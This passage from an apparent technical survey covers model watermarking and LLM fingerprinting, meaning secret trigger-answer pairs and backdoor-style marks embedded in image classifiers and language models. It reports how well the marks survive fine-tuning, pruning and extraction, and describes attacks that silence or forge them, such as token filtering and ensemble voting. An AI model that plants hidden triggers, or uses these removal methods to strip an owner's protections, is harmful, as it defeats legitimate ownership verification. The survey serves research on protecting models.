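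These calculations overstate MAT's strength, because an unmarked network also misclassifies ambiguous pictures. Li, Maharana and Guo allow for this by comparing the suspect with an unmarked network trained on the same clean data, using a standard test of whether two match rates differ. When the thief saw only the top label for each input, a version of MAT without the extra penalty kept 37% of its triggers, yet the p-value was about 0.1, too weak to support a claim. A rival scheme kept only 10% but reached a p-value of 0.001. The published p-values imply that the unmarked network matched roughly a quarter to a third of MAT's triggers. The ambiguity that helps the mark survive extraction also makes innocent models match more triggers, so the owner needs a higher threshold.

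A scheme that can put its pattern on any photograph would not run out of trigger images. A scheme for language models would not run out of questions either, but there too the share of triggers that survives removal attempts falls as the trigger set grows.

### Thousands of secret questions

Owners of language models embed pairs of secret questions and chosen answers, called fingerprints. Most schemes use a few. *ForgetMark* (2026) embeds 100 and compares its method with others that use 8 and 10.

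Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, embedded up to 24,576 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. Earlier schemes that paired natural questions with random answers began to damage the model noticeably after 256. Random answers are costly because the model has to change a great deal to produce something it would otherwise consider absurd. The new method, Perinucleus sampling, chooses answers that are unusual but sensible:

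1. A language model writes the opening of an ordinary English sentence, which serves as the trigger.
2. The model to be marked lists possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) from most to least likely.
3. The owner sets aside the top tokens that together account for 80% of the probability.
4. The owner picks one of the next three tokens at random as the chosen answer.

One pair matches a sentence about proteins playing a vital role with the chosen continuation "as enzymes in the body". While embedding the pairs, the owner also mixes in text from the original model and keeps pulling the weights back toward their original values.

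To measure survival, the researchers fine-tuned the marked model on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and responses. Of 1,024 pairs, 77% survived, or about 790. With 8,192 pairs, the share fell to just over 60%, but more than 4,900 pairs still worked. When the pairs matched English questions with random answers, only 8.9% of 1,024 survived under the same safeguards.

The share falls because the safeguards limit how far the model can change. As the owner adds pairs, the model gives each chosen answer a lower probability on average, so more answers are close to being forgotten. Without the safeguards, 97% of 1,024 pairs survived, but the model's average score on six standard tests was 58.0 instead of 61.1.

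In *From Construction to Injection*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a different embedding method. They used knowledge editing, which changes selected weights directly, to put between 10 and 200 pairs into a three-billion-parameter Llama model. They then pruned 40% of the weights.

| Pairs embedded | Working before pruning | Working after pruning | Approximate number left | Question-answering accuracy before pruning |
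|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 90.0% | 9 | 64.8% |
| 50 | 100% | 85.6% | 43 | 64.8% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 82.4% | 82 | 64.6% |
| 200 | 96.8% | 75.8% | 152 | 64.5% |

As the set grew, each pair became more fragile, but the total number of surviving pairs kept rising, unlike in the multi-view experiment. For language models, at least up to the sizes tested, a larger set leaves the owner with more evidence after ordinary fine-tuning or pruning.

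Nasery, Hayase and colleagues put a limit on false accusations that does not depend on how unrelated models behave. The owner secretly picks each answer from k candidates, so no unrelated model can match it with a probability above 1/k. If the owner tests M pairs and requires m matches, with m above M/k, the probability of a false accusation is at most

exp(−(2/M)·(m − M/k)²).

With k = 3 and 60% of the pairs surviving, the bound on the chance of a false match is 24% for 10 pairs but about 7 in 10 million for 100. The guarantee is weak when survival is low. When the researchers averaged the marked model with an unmarked relative, giving the marked one a fifth of the weight, about 11% of 1,024 pairs survived. Under the bound, an unrelated model could match a third of the pairs, so the owner would have to rely instead on measurements of how many pairs unrelated models match.

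In another test, altering the triggers preserved detection where adding more did not. A service running a stolen model can put its own instructions before every question, which changes the input much as rotation changes a picture. This cut detection to 55.1% for 1,024 pairs and 54.2% for 4,096, so quadrupling the set did not make individual triggers more robust. When the owner applied watermark augmentation to text by embedding the pairs with a variety of such instructions, detection rose to over 98% for both sets.

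Large sets also let an owner prove ownership more than once. Each proof may require revealing the questions, which other thieves can then block. If each claim uses up 100 questions, 8,192 are enough for about 80 claims. Large sets are also useful when an owner gives differently marked copies to many customers and some of them compare copies to find the marks. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues simulated 2,048 copies, each containing a random 24% of the pairs, with three customers working together. With more than 2,048 pairs in total, or about 500 per copy, the owner could almost always identify one of the three. At that size, the three copies share about 29 pairs, which comparison doesn't expose because all three give the same answers.

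Instead of adding triggers, an owner can accept more answers to each one. Li, Yi and colleagues gave each trigger several acceptable answers, so that if pruning weakens one, another may still work. One trigger asks for the model's licence in a mixture of Japanese and Russian, and any of five well-known software licences counts as a match. After pruning, 90.0% of triggers worked with several answers each, compared with 81.4% with a single answer. Too many answers weakened the mark again because they competed during embedding. Accepting five answers also gives an unmarked model five ways to match by chance, although none of the three unmarked models in the study did.

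### Attacks that silence every pair at once

With a large set of triggers, an owner can prove ownership even if only some survive, but not if none do. Results differ on how often fine-tuning removes them all. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning removed none of the marks from three schemes, including Chain&Hash, which pairs unusual questions with random words. In *KinGuard* (2026), however, two passes of fine-tuning erased Chain&Hash completely. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a different set of conversations removed all the marks from a scheme labelled "SF", probably Scalable Fingerprinting.

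The training data explains part of the variation. In *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), a nine-billion-parameter model kept 88.1% of its marks after fine-tuning on general instructions and 94.2% after fine-tuning on mathematics. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues also found that mathematics did less damage, and suggest this is because its questions are less like the triggers. They saw more forgetting with more training examples. An owner therefore cannot count on a 60% survival rate measured after one kind of fine-tuning.

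Other attacks don't change the weights and instead exploit a property that all the pairs share. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten schemes, using sets of 16 and 128 pairs. Their most effective attack on memorised answers exploits the unusually high probability the model assigns to them. The thief's service checks the first few tokens of every reply. When a token's probability is suspiciously high, the service blocks that token and close variants, such as "paris" for "Paris", and the model generates a different one. The attack leaves most ordinary replies unchanged.

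Against 16 Perinucleus pairs, this attack prevented every match and reduced the model's usefulness by less than 5%. The thief doesn't need to know any of the questions, so the same filter would block more pairs of the same kind. When the set contains thousands of pairs, the model is less confident of each answer, so some answers might escape the filter, but the attack tests stopped at 128 pairs. The lower confidence would also make the answers easier to erase by fine-tuning.

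The number of triggers matters more when the attack is slightly less than perfect. Nasery, Contente and colleagues report an attack that silenced 95% of 128 Chain&Hash pairs, which would leave about six working. If an unrelated model had a 1% chance of matching each pair, it would match six or more only about 0.2% of the time, so the owner would still have a good case. With 16 pairs, the same attack would leave about one match.

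Fu and colleagues suppress the marks by running three models together. At each step, every model lists its 20 likeliest next tokens, and the service normally keeps only those that appear on at least two lists. A secret answer embedded in one model appears only on that model's list, so the service drops it. This blocked every mark of all three schemes, again without any knowledge of the questions, and did not reduce average accuracy. The thief has to run two other models of similar quality, which is expensive and weakens the reason for stealing one. Perinucleus answers might survive this better than the random words of Chain&Hash, since other models may also consider them likely enough to list, but the study did not test them.

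Nasery, Contente and colleagues recommend making fingerprints independent, so that learning about some reveals nothing about the rest. They could discover answers from a Perinucleus set by counting which words the marked model used unusually often. A larger set that reuses the same words would give an attacker more occurrences to count. The same concern applies to image triggers that share a pattern or a label. Lu and colleagues tested their Dehydra attack on sets of up to 5,000 triggers. Varied triggers avoid a shared weakness but take up more of the network's limited capacity.

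## Can several watermarks protect one model together?

An owner who doubts that any single mark will last can embed several kinds. The cat classifier might carry the white square, a set of abstract pictures with assorted labels, and a message in its weights. Different kinds of mark often have different weaknesses, as Lee and colleagues' fine-tuning tests showed. A thief has to defeat all three marks, and each extra attack requires more computation and usually reduces clean accuracy somewhat.

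### The odds that one mark survives

If each of k marks survives an attack with probability s, independently of the others, the probability that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − s)^k.

If each mark survives 30% of the time, at least one survives about 66% of the time with three marks and 97% of the time with ten.

In practice, one attack can damage several marks at once. Suppose half of all thieves use a gentle attack, which each mark survives independently with probability 0.6, and the other half use a harsh attack that destroys every mark. Each mark still survives 30% of the time overall, but at least one of three marks survives only 47% of the time, and adding more marks can never raise this above 50%. Model extraction often destroys every mark, and Dehydra targets many kinds of mark with one procedure.

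A weak mark that fails for different reasons can therefore help the owner more than another strong one. In the example, a fourth mark of the same kind raises the owner's chances from 47% to 49%. A mark that always fails under the gentle attack but survives the harsh one 20% of the time raises them to 57%, although it survives only 10% of the time overall.

Extra marks also give an unrelated model more chances to match by accident. If each of k marks has a false-claim rate of q and the owner needs only one to pass, the overall rate can reach kq. Three marks at 1% each bring it to almost 3%. Raising the threshold slightly corrects this. With 100 triggers, ten classes and random labels, a threshold of 18 matches keeps the risk at about 1% for a single mark. With three marks, requiring 20 matches on any one of them keeps the total below 1%.

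The owner can also add the counts together. If three damaged marks each keep 17 matches in 100, none reaches the threshold of 20, but together they keep 51 in 300, and an unrelated model would match that many or more less than 0.1% of the time. The owner has to choose this rule in advance, because picking whichever rule gives the better result increases the chance of error.

### Ten triggers in one network

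Research on backdoor attacks provides a large test of whether marks can share a network. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, a study they revised in 2025, embedded ten types of trigger in image classifiers. The triggers included a single altered pixel, a small checkerboard, an optimised patch, a wave pattern, a colour filter, a slight warping of the whole picture, and a pattern that changes from picture to picture. The researchers embedded them in three ways:

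- Parallel: each trigger marks its own share of the training pictures, and the network learns all ten together.
- Sequential: the network learns one trigger after another, with ten passes of training for each.
- Hybrid: several triggers overlap on the same picture, with one label for the combination.

The experiments also varied the label given to marked pictures, using one class shared by all triggers, the class after the picture's original one in the list, or a random class. The formula for the random option draws a new class for every picture, but the high success rates suggest that each trigger had one fixed random class, since a network cannot predict a new random label for a picture it has never seen.

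With parallel embedding on CIFAR-10, the average success rate of the ten triggers depended heavily on the number of marked pictures:

| Marked share of training data | Pictures per trigger | Shared class | Next class | Random class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 99% | 88% | 86% |
| 1% | 50 | 83% | 38% | 66% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 64% | 15% | 41% |
| 0.2% | 10 | 33% | 3% | 23% |

At the highest rate, the triggers worked almost as well together as they did separately. On a ResNet-18 network with a shared class, they succeeded 97.95% of the time when all were in one network and 97.96% when each was in its own. Clean accuracy was 92.9% and 93.1%, respectively.

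At the lowest rate, with ten pictures each and a shared class, the changing pattern still worked 90% of the time, while one of the smoother patterns worked 2% of the time. Li, He and colleagues attribute this difference to the strength of each trigger, not to interference. On larger pictures from a 20-class part of ImageNet, with 1% of the data marked and a shared class, patterns that covered the whole picture worked 53% to 65% of the time, but two small patches stayed below 8%.

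Embedding the marks one after another worked much worse. The single-pixel trigger worked 92% of the time at first, 41% after the network had learned the checkerboard, and 2% after it had learned the optimised patch. Almost every trigger weakened in this way, an effect known as overwriting. An owner should therefore embed all the marks together, or keep training on the earlier ones while adding new ones.

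Some triggers also activated one another. The optimised patch set off the response trained for the checkerboard every time, and learning the changing pattern restored the checkerboard response from 45% to 100%. Li, He and colleagues suspect that such triggers have similar pixel patterns and rely on some of the same neurons. Owners should therefore be aware that two marks that activate each other may not be independent. If they share neurons, pruning those neurons can remove both.

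The hybrid trigger combined the checkerboard, the changing pattern, the colour filter and the warping in one picture. The combination worked at least 90% of the time, but by the end of training the filter alone worked 53% of the time and the warping alone 21%. The owner therefore cannot rely on each of the four patterns as a separate mark.

### Removing the ten triggers

Li, He and colleagues then tried to detect and remove the parallel triggers. They count eight defences, four for detection and four for removal, but they report removal results for five methods.

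The four detection methods performed well when all triggers had the same label. When the labels varied, their detection scores fell by nearly 50% for next-class labels and 40% for random ones, and none could identify the backdoored classes. One of them, Neural Cleanse, looks for a class that needs an unusually small change to make the model assign other classes' images to it, so no class stands out when every class has a backdoor.

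To remove the watermarks, the researchers used 500 clean images, 1% of the training set. The table gives the average success rate across the ten triggers after removal. The last column shows how many triggers stayed above 20%, Guo and colleagues' usual threshold for CIFAR-10.

| Removal method | Clean accuracy, shared class | Remaining success, shared class | Next class | Random class | Triggers above 20%, shared class |
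|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 98% | 82% | 88% | 10 |
| Fine-tuning | 91.4% | 80% | 70% | 86% | 9 |
| Fine-pruning (pruning, then fine-tuning) | 83.0% | 65% | 64% | 80% | 10 |
| Neural attention distillation | 85.5% | 31% | 54% | 63% | 8 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 85.3% | 10% | 68% | 79% | 1 |
| Anti-backdoor model | 89.5% | 24% | 49% | 68% | 8 |

These are the published averages; some for fine-tuning and the anti-backdoor model differ by about two points from the mean of the individual results.

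With a shared class, adversarial neuron pruning, which removes the neurons most sensitive to small disturbances, cut the single-pixel trigger to 0%. This contradicts the conclusion of Li, He and colleagues that no method fully eliminated any of the ten triggers. Pruning left two other triggers at about 1%, and only the wave pattern, at 43%, stayed above 20%. The wave pattern alone would have been enough for an owner who had embedded all ten. The attack also lowered clean accuracy by almost nine points, more than the five that Lukas and colleagues allow.

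With next-class or random labels, every trigger stayed above 20% under every removal method, except that pruning cut the warping trigger with random labels to 3%. Pruning strengthened some triggers, raising an altered version of the checkerboard with random labels from 39% to 84%. Varied labels made these triggers harder to remove, which supports mixing labels when an owner combines several marks.

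### What carries over to watermarks

A typical watermark has 100 triggers, or 0.2% of CIFAR-10's training pictures. Ten watermarks would make up 2%, which falls between the first two rows of the table of marked shares. An owner also has more control than the attackers in this study, who can only add marked pictures to a dataset. The owner can show the network each trigger as often as necessary, as Adi and colleagues did by adding two triggers to every batch. The owner may therefore be able to avoid the poor results at low marked shares.

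The success rates also differ from watermark accuracy because they measure how often a pattern works on new pictures, while most owners test memorised ones. The study did not include abstract pictures with individual labels, so it does not show whether several memorised sets would coexist equally well.

The evidence that the marks resist removal is weaker than it looks. Lee and colleagues gave their attacker half of a test set, or 5,000 pictures for CIFAR-10, ten times as many as the attacker had here. The removal experiments also lack a comparison with networks that carry only one trigger, so it is unclear how much of the resistance came from having ten. In preliminary tests, Li, He and colleagues used unlearning to expose the backdoors and then applied a removal method. These combinations cut trigger success to 3% or less and kept clean accuracy above 90%. If further tests confirm this,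 one combined attack would defeat all ten marks.

Tests with actual ownership marks are smaller. *Deep Model Intellectual Property Protection via Deep Watermarking* (2021) hides logos in the pictures that an image-processing network produces. Training with ten different logos instead of one lowered picture quality from 47.76 to 41.87 decibels, which is still good, and the logos survived model extraction about as often as before. However, all ten use the same hiding method, so an attack on that method threatens them all. *Signpost Watermarking* (Agarwal, Asnani and Collomosse, 2026) describes the limited interference between independently trained image watermarks as a lucky accident and proposes training them to coexist.

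### A mark that resists a second mark

Because marks can coexist, a thief can also add one to a stolen network and claim to own it. Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, gave an attacker 5,000 original training pictures and a network marked by Adi and colleagues' method. On CIFAR-10, ten passes of training brought the thief's mark to 98%, while the owner's mark stayed at 98% and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. Adding a second mark was just as easy when the first was a text pattern of the kind that Molloy, Zhang and colleagues proposed.

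Their alternative, null embedding, ties the mark to the network's ordinary work. The owner chooses a small pattern p of black and white positions, usually six by six pixels. In a marked picture, the white positions take the value λ = 2,000 and the black ones −2,000, while ordinary pixels lie between 0 and 1. The owner trains the network from the start to ignore these extreme values:

F(x ⊕ [p, λ]) = F(x) = y,

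where x is any picture, y its true label, and ⊕ the replacement of pixels. A thief's pattern would require the network to ignore different pixels. In theory, the network would first have to unlearn its existing way of classifying pictures.

Some networks ignore certain pixels without being trained to, so Li, Wenger and colleagues add a second test. The owner swaps black and white in the pattern and trains the network to give a chosen label whenever the reversed pattern appears. A claim succeeds only if the network passes both tests at least 80% of the time. The pattern, its position and the chosen label come from a hash of the owner's digital signature, which links the mark to the owner.

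When a thief tried to add a second null-embedded mark on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 86% to 24%, and accuracy on the new mark reached only 14%. On handwritten digits, adding a second mark took about ten times as much training as building a marked network from scratch, even with all the original data. In another test on digits, a very low learning rate kept clean accuracy at 91% to 95%, but accuracy on the thief's mark still reached only 13% to 19%. The drop in clean accuracy may therefore be partly due to the large weight changes that the mark's extreme inputs cause.

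The thieves in these tests all used null embedding. An ordinary trigger set contains no extreme values, and the marked networks tolerated 50 passes of ordinary fine-tuning without losing accuracy, so a thief could probably still add a trigger set of abstract pictures. Null embedding would then settle the dispute only if the judge rejected every other kind of mark, including any the owner had added as a reserve.

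Li, Wenger and colleagues report that they could embed several null marks during the initial training without losing accuracy. They recommend revealing only one in a dispute, so that the others remain secret. Once training ends, neither the owner nor a thief can add or replace a null mark without retraining the network from scratch.

A single mark lowered clean accuracy from 87.6% to 85.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.1% to 97.8% on faces. On four other tasks, accuracy changed by half a percentage point or less in either direction.

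In *Extending Null Embedding for Deep Neural Network (DNN) Watermarking*, Altınay, İşler and Erkin (2025) tried to reduce this loss of accuracy by changing the pattern's shape. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 82.9% for an unmarked network, 82.4% with the original square, 82.8% with a triangle and 83.0% with a circle. With only five training runs per shape and differences this small, the gain could be due to chance. They did not test whether the new shapes still resist a second mark.

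They also dropped the reversed-pattern test as unnecessary, which is risky. On handwritten digits, networks with no watermark passed the remaining test 95% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of more than four percentage points. The proposed threshold is 99%, so an unmarked network could plausibly exceed it.

### Conflicts with other protections

A watermark may also have to share the network with protections that serve other purposes. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained more than 1,000 models to find out which ones work together. They counted a pair of protections as conflicting if, for example, clean accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points or watermark accuracy by more than 30.

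One conflict was between trigger sets and differentially private training, which prevents a model from revealing much about any single training example. It does this by limiting how far each example can change the weights and adding random noise. This makes a trigger set harder to learn, because the network has to memorise a few unusual examples. With 100 triggers, watermark accuracy fell significantly on all three datasets, while clean accuracy stayed close to its level under private training alone.

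Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny deceptive changes to its inputs, also conflicts with watermarking. Szyller and Asokan expected it to make triggers harder to memorise, and the triggers to make the network easier to deceive. Adjusting the strength of the mechanisms did not make both work well. Redesigning the ownership check resolved the conflict with private training but not the one with adversarial training.

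These protections can also make more than one kind of ownership mark fail. Szyller and Asokan examined a second kind, which hides slight changes in a tenth of the training pictures, and predicted that private training would weaken it for the same reason. An owner who combined this mark with a trigger set might lose both.

The order in which protections are applied can also matter. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) predicts a conflict when one protection relies on a weakness that a later one repairs. For example, an owner who adds a backdoor watermark and then applies a defence against poisoned training data could erase the watermark.

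### Who marked the model first?

If the owner and the thief can both show a judge working marks, having more of them doesn't prove who trained the network, because the thief can add as many as the owner. Adi and colleagues proposed fine-tuning the disputed network and trusting the mark that lasts longer. But when Li, Wenger and colleagues repeated that test on three tasks, the thief's mark kept an average accuracy of 82%, while the owner's fell to 57%.

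A thief need not even change the network. Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, forged triggers for a finished network as follows:

1. Pick some pictures and assign them random labels.
2. Add faint noise to each picture.
3. Adjust the noise, leaving the weights alone, until the network gives the assigned labels.

The network gave every forged picture its assigned label, and the process took about 100 seconds, or 5% of the original training time. After fine-tuning for CIFAR-100, the forged triggers scored 28% and the real ones 25%. Fan and colleagues prove that such forgeries are always possible if the network's ordinary accuracy does not depend on the mark. Their solution makes the network work properly only with a secret "passport", but Li, Wenger and colleagues object that an attacker can reconstruct a usable one.

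When both claims are valid, the judge can settle many of these disputes by accepting the one whose owner deposited a commitment first. But the earlier date favours a false claim if the accuser prepared and deposited it before the other person's network existed. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), the accuser deposits evidence designed to match networks that other people will later train on similar data. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes the same weakness in methods that recognise a model without embedding a mark. A judge who accepts many kinds of mark gives the accuser more ways to prepare a false claim.

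*ChainMarks* restricts how triggers can be constructed. The owner applies a one-way hash function to a secret key to produce the first trigger, a noise-like picture, then hashes each picture to produce the next, up to 100. The labels come from the owner's digital signature, written as a number with one digit per trigger. A forger who adjusts the noise in one picture breaks its link to the others, and cannot repair the chain with the usual optimisation methods because hash functions have no useful gradient. The scheme resisted this forgery, which succeeded against four earlier schemes. The owner can also reveal 20 triggers in one dispute and keep the other 80 secret for later ones.

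However, the low threshold of 14 matches in 100 also makes forgery easier. When the researchers fed random inputs to a ResNet-18 network for CIFAR-10, 99.6% of them landed in a single class. A forger's chain also looks like random noise, so the number of matches depends mainly on how often that class appears among the forger's labels. Unless the judge fixes everyone's signature in advance, a forger could keep generating signatures until that class appears at least 14 times, which would take about eight attempts on average. A threshold of 50 would cut each forged signature's chance of passing to less than one in 10²². Many real marks would still pass, since watermark accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 67% after attacks.

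The hash chain does not prevent a thief from training a chain of their own into the stolen network, and the 17 attacks in the *ChainMarks* comparison do not include this one. Yao, Song and Jin (2026), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, address it for messages in the weights. Their scheme, NeuralMark, hashes a secret key into a message of 256 bits, then uses the message to choose where to store it:

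1. Repeat the message along a list of the network's weights.
2. Keep only the weights that line up with a 1, which is about half of them.
3. Do this four times, leaving about a sixteenth of the list.
4. Average the remaining weights in groups and train them to encode the message.

A thief with a different key selects mostly different weights, so the two messages rarely overlap. In one test of NeuralMark, the thief fine-tuned the network for another task and embedded a new message 1,000 times as strongly as the owner's. The owner's message remained fully readable, while those of three older schemes fell to between 50% and 59%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A higher learning rate erased NeuralMark's message but also reduced clean accuracy from about 94% to 75%.

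The thief's message was also fully readable in every test. Yao and colleagues resolve the dispute by asking each side for a copy that contains only its own mark. The owner still has the original network, which the thief never marked, but every copy the thief has also contains the owner's message. Extra marks help because the thief would have to remove all of them to produce a convincing original. This works only if nobody can forge the marks on a finished network. Otherwise, the thief could find a mark in the owner's original too, as Fan and colleagues did with ordinary triggers.

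## Does redundancy in the weights help?

An owner can also add redundancy by changing how the weights hold the mark. One method makes the triggers work across a range of weights close to those of the finished network, so slight changes to the weights do not disable the triggers. It did well in its inventors' tests, but an independent comparison found no consistent advantage over ordinary embedding. A second method writes every bit of a secret message into a very large number of weights. This makes the message very hard to erase, but a thief can still stop the owner from finding it.

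### Unmarked networks close by

A network's weights form a list of numbers, θ, which marks a point in a space with millions of dimensions. Fine-tuning moves the network away from that point. In *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how far the network has to move to lose its watermark, as a share of ‖θ‖, the point's distance from the origin. Forty steps of fine-tuning moved an ordinary watermarked network by 14% and removed most of the mark, while clean accuracy stayed high. A move of 3% was enough to remove most of the mark when it was in the direction that damaged the mark fastest.

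Their remedy, adversarial parameter perturbation (APP), looks for these unmarked neighbours during training and teaches them the mark again. At each step, the owner does the following:

1. Compute the usual correction to the weights from a batch of ordinary pictures.
2. Find a small change δ to the weights that makes the triggers fail.
3. Compute the correction that would make the triggers work again at θ + δ.
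4. Apply both corrections to θ.

With L for the average penalty on wrong answers, the objective is

min over θ of [ L(θ; ordinary pictures) + α · max L(θ + δ; triggers) ], where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε‖θ‖.

Nobody can compute the exact worst change for a large network, so APP takes a single step of length ε‖θ‖ in the direction that raises the trigger penalty fastest. On CIFAR-10, ε is 2% and α, the weight given to the triggers, is 0.01.

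The method failed at first. Over six removal attacks, text triggers kept an average watermark accuracy of only 17%, compared with 40% after ordinary embedding. The problem was batch normalisation, which many image networks use to rescale the signals in each layer by the average and spread of the current batch. The researchers had passed the triggers through in separate batches, so the averages came from the triggers alone, whereas a thief fine-tunes on ordinary pictures. Using the averages from ordinary pictures for the triggers too raised the accuracy to 90%.

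In these tests the owner trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of CIFAR-10's training pictures, with 1% of them replaced by triggers labelled "airplane". The attacker had the other 20%. Watermark accuracy after each attack was:

| Attack | Text: ordinary | Text: APP | Noise: ordinary | Noise: APP | Unrelated: ordinary | Unrelated: APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57% | 97% | 28% | 67% | 19% | 96% |
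| Fine-pruning | 75% | 98% | 28% | 76% | 25% | 95% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 25% | 100% | 15% | 84% | 22% | 100% |
| Neural attention distillation | 48% | 91% | 4% | 24% | 3% | 89% |
| Mode connectivity repair | 17% | 85% | 11% | 69% | 11% | 87% |
| Neural network laundering | 21% | 69% | 1% | 3% | 67% | 94% |

Mode connectivity repair picks a network on a path between the stolen network and a fine-tuned version of it. Laundering reconstructs the trigger pattern and resets the neurons that respond to it. It did little against unrelated pictures used as triggers because they have no common pattern to reconstruct.

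The gains were smaller on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Average watermark accuracy after the six attacks rose from 20% to 60% for text triggers, from 10% to 34% for noise, and from 49% to 93% for unrelated pictures. The noise average includes a misleading score of 96% after adversarial neuron pruning. That attack also cut the network's clean accuracy from 71% to 31%, which left the network of little use to a thief.

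Widening the neighbourhood helped only up to a point. For text triggers on CIFAR-10, the average after attack was 71% with ε at 0.5%, 90% at 2% and 88% at 4%. Even 4% is far less than the 14% distance that fine-tuning moved the weights in the first experiment. APP can still work at that distance because fine-tuning does not move the weights directly towards the mark's weakest point, but it is not guaranteed to. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that a real thief has no distance limit and only has to preserve clean accuracy.

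Yu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image*, adapt the idea for owners who cannot use the original training data. They cut thousands of patches from one unrelated photograph, put a trigger on some of them, and fine-tune the network while searching for harmful weight changes. They limit each layer's change to a fixed share of that layer's weights, because the spread of weights differs between layers.

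### A guarantee for small changes

Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, train the mark against random changes to the weights instead of the worst one. During training they add noise to the weights, compute the correction for the triggers, and average it over many draws of noise. This lets them prove that no sufficiently small change to the weights removes the mark.

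The proof concerns a special way of checking. The owner makes many copies of the suspect network, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, and measures watermark accuracy on each copy. The score M(θ) is the median. If Q_p(θ) is the level that a share p of the copies fall below, then for every change δ shorter than ε,

M(θ + δ) ≥ Q_p(θ), with p = Φ(−ε/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For ε = σ = 1, p is about 16%. If 84% of the noisy copies have a watermark accuracy of at least 51%, the median will still be at least 51% after any change shorter than 1. This holds because the change only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. A region that contains 84% of a normal cloud still contains at least half of it after a shift of one standard deviation in any direction.

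For text triggers on CIFAR-10, the guaranteed score was 100% for changes up to 0.6, 93% at 0.8, 51% at 1.0 and 5% at 1.2. Increasing σ from 1 to 1.2 raised the guaranteed score at 1.0 from 51% to 98%.

These distances are short. Bansal and colleagues found that the first pass of fine-tuning over the data moved the weights by 2.85 at a low learning rate and by about 20 at a rate ten times higher. A thief who fine-tunes the network therefore leaves the guaranteed region within a third of a pass. The researchers call a guarantee beyond a distance of 1.8 meaningless, because a change of that size in the worst direction reduces CIFAR-10 accuracy to 8%. But a thief avoids that direction, and can change the weights by much more without ruining the network.

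The guarantee also requires access to the weights, since the owner cannot add noise to a network behind a web service. Testing noisy copies can give a very different result from testing the network itself. After 50 passes of low-rate fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the noisy copies still scored 100%, but the network itself gave the chosen label for only 9% of the triggers, compared with 17% for an ordinary watermark. A judge should also run the noisy check on unmarked networks, because all the text triggers carry the same label, and a network that noise has reduced to giving one answer for everything could score 100% by accident.

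When the mark was checked only through queries, the method did better against a thief who retrained the stolen network on its own predicted labels, keeping 81% of triggers compared with 30%. Averaged over the six attacks in Gan and colleagues' tests, which also checked the mark through queries, it did worse than ordinary embedding for all three trigger types on all three datasets. One likely reason is that a random step among millions of dimensions hardly moves in any particular direction. Random noise therefore seldom reaches the few directions in which the mark is weak, whereas APP searches for them.

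Watermark augmentation changes the trigger x to T(x), while these methods change the weights:

- augmentation: ℓ(f(T(x); θ), y)
- weight perturbation: ℓ(f(x; θ + δ), y)

Weight perturbation therefore prepares the mark for fine-tuning and pruning, which augmentation does not address. PST combines distorted queries with fine-tuning, so an owner has reason to use both defences. An objective that trains on T(x) and θ + δ together would be easy to formulate, but the tests of APP leave out query distortion on the grounds that it does little against trigger watermarks, whereas PST's results suggest that it has more effect than that.

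### An independent comparison

Ngo and colleagues, who invented neither APP nor the certified method, ran the most useful check on these claims. They set aside 200 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to make triggers, or used 200 photographs of house numbers for the unrelated kind. They trained and watermarked the network with 70% of the remaining images and kept the other 30%, about 15,000, for the attacker.

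They compared five embedding methods: Adi and colleagues' ordinary method, ROWBACK, the certified method, APP, and entangled watermarks, which force the network to represent triggers and ordinary pictures with the same internal features. They tried each with noise, text, unrelated and adversarially altered triggers. All five were tested on ResNet-18, and three also on a small vision transformer, which processes a picture as a series of patches. The attacker fine-tuned for 50 passes at a learning rate of 0.0001, 0.0005 or 0.001.

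Watermark accuracy started at or near 100% in most cases and fell with all five methods. No method was consistently best across trigger types, labels and learning rates. ROWBACK, which spreads the mark over the layers, usually lost the most. Scores for noise triggers varied widely even at the lowest learning rate, so the outcome depended partly on when the attacker stopped. APP succeeded most clearly on the vision transformer, where it kept high watermark accuracy at the lowest learning rate.

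This is a much weaker result for APP than the 96% and 97% that its inventors, Gan and colleagues, reported in their fine-tuning tests. The two studies differ in ways that could matter. Gan and colleagues had about 400 marked pictures instead of 200, gave the attacker 10,000 pictures instead of 15,000, fine-tuned for 30 passes instead of 50, and used a different optimiser. An owner cannot choose the attacker's settings, so it is safer to plan on the assumption that no method wins consistently.

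Fixed-class triggers usually outlasted triggers with assorted labels. Ngo and colleagues suggest that assorted labels use more of the network's capacity and leave too few examples of each. Varied labels had made several removal methods less effective when one network held ten patterns, but those patterns had many more marked pictures.

They also tested model extraction. The attacker trained a new network of the same design on the owner's training pictures, labelled by the stolen network. All triggers had the label "airplane", and the new network gave that label at these rates:

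| Network and trigger | Ordinary | ROWBACK | Certified | Entangled | APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, text | 2% | 7% | 5% | 9% | 4% |
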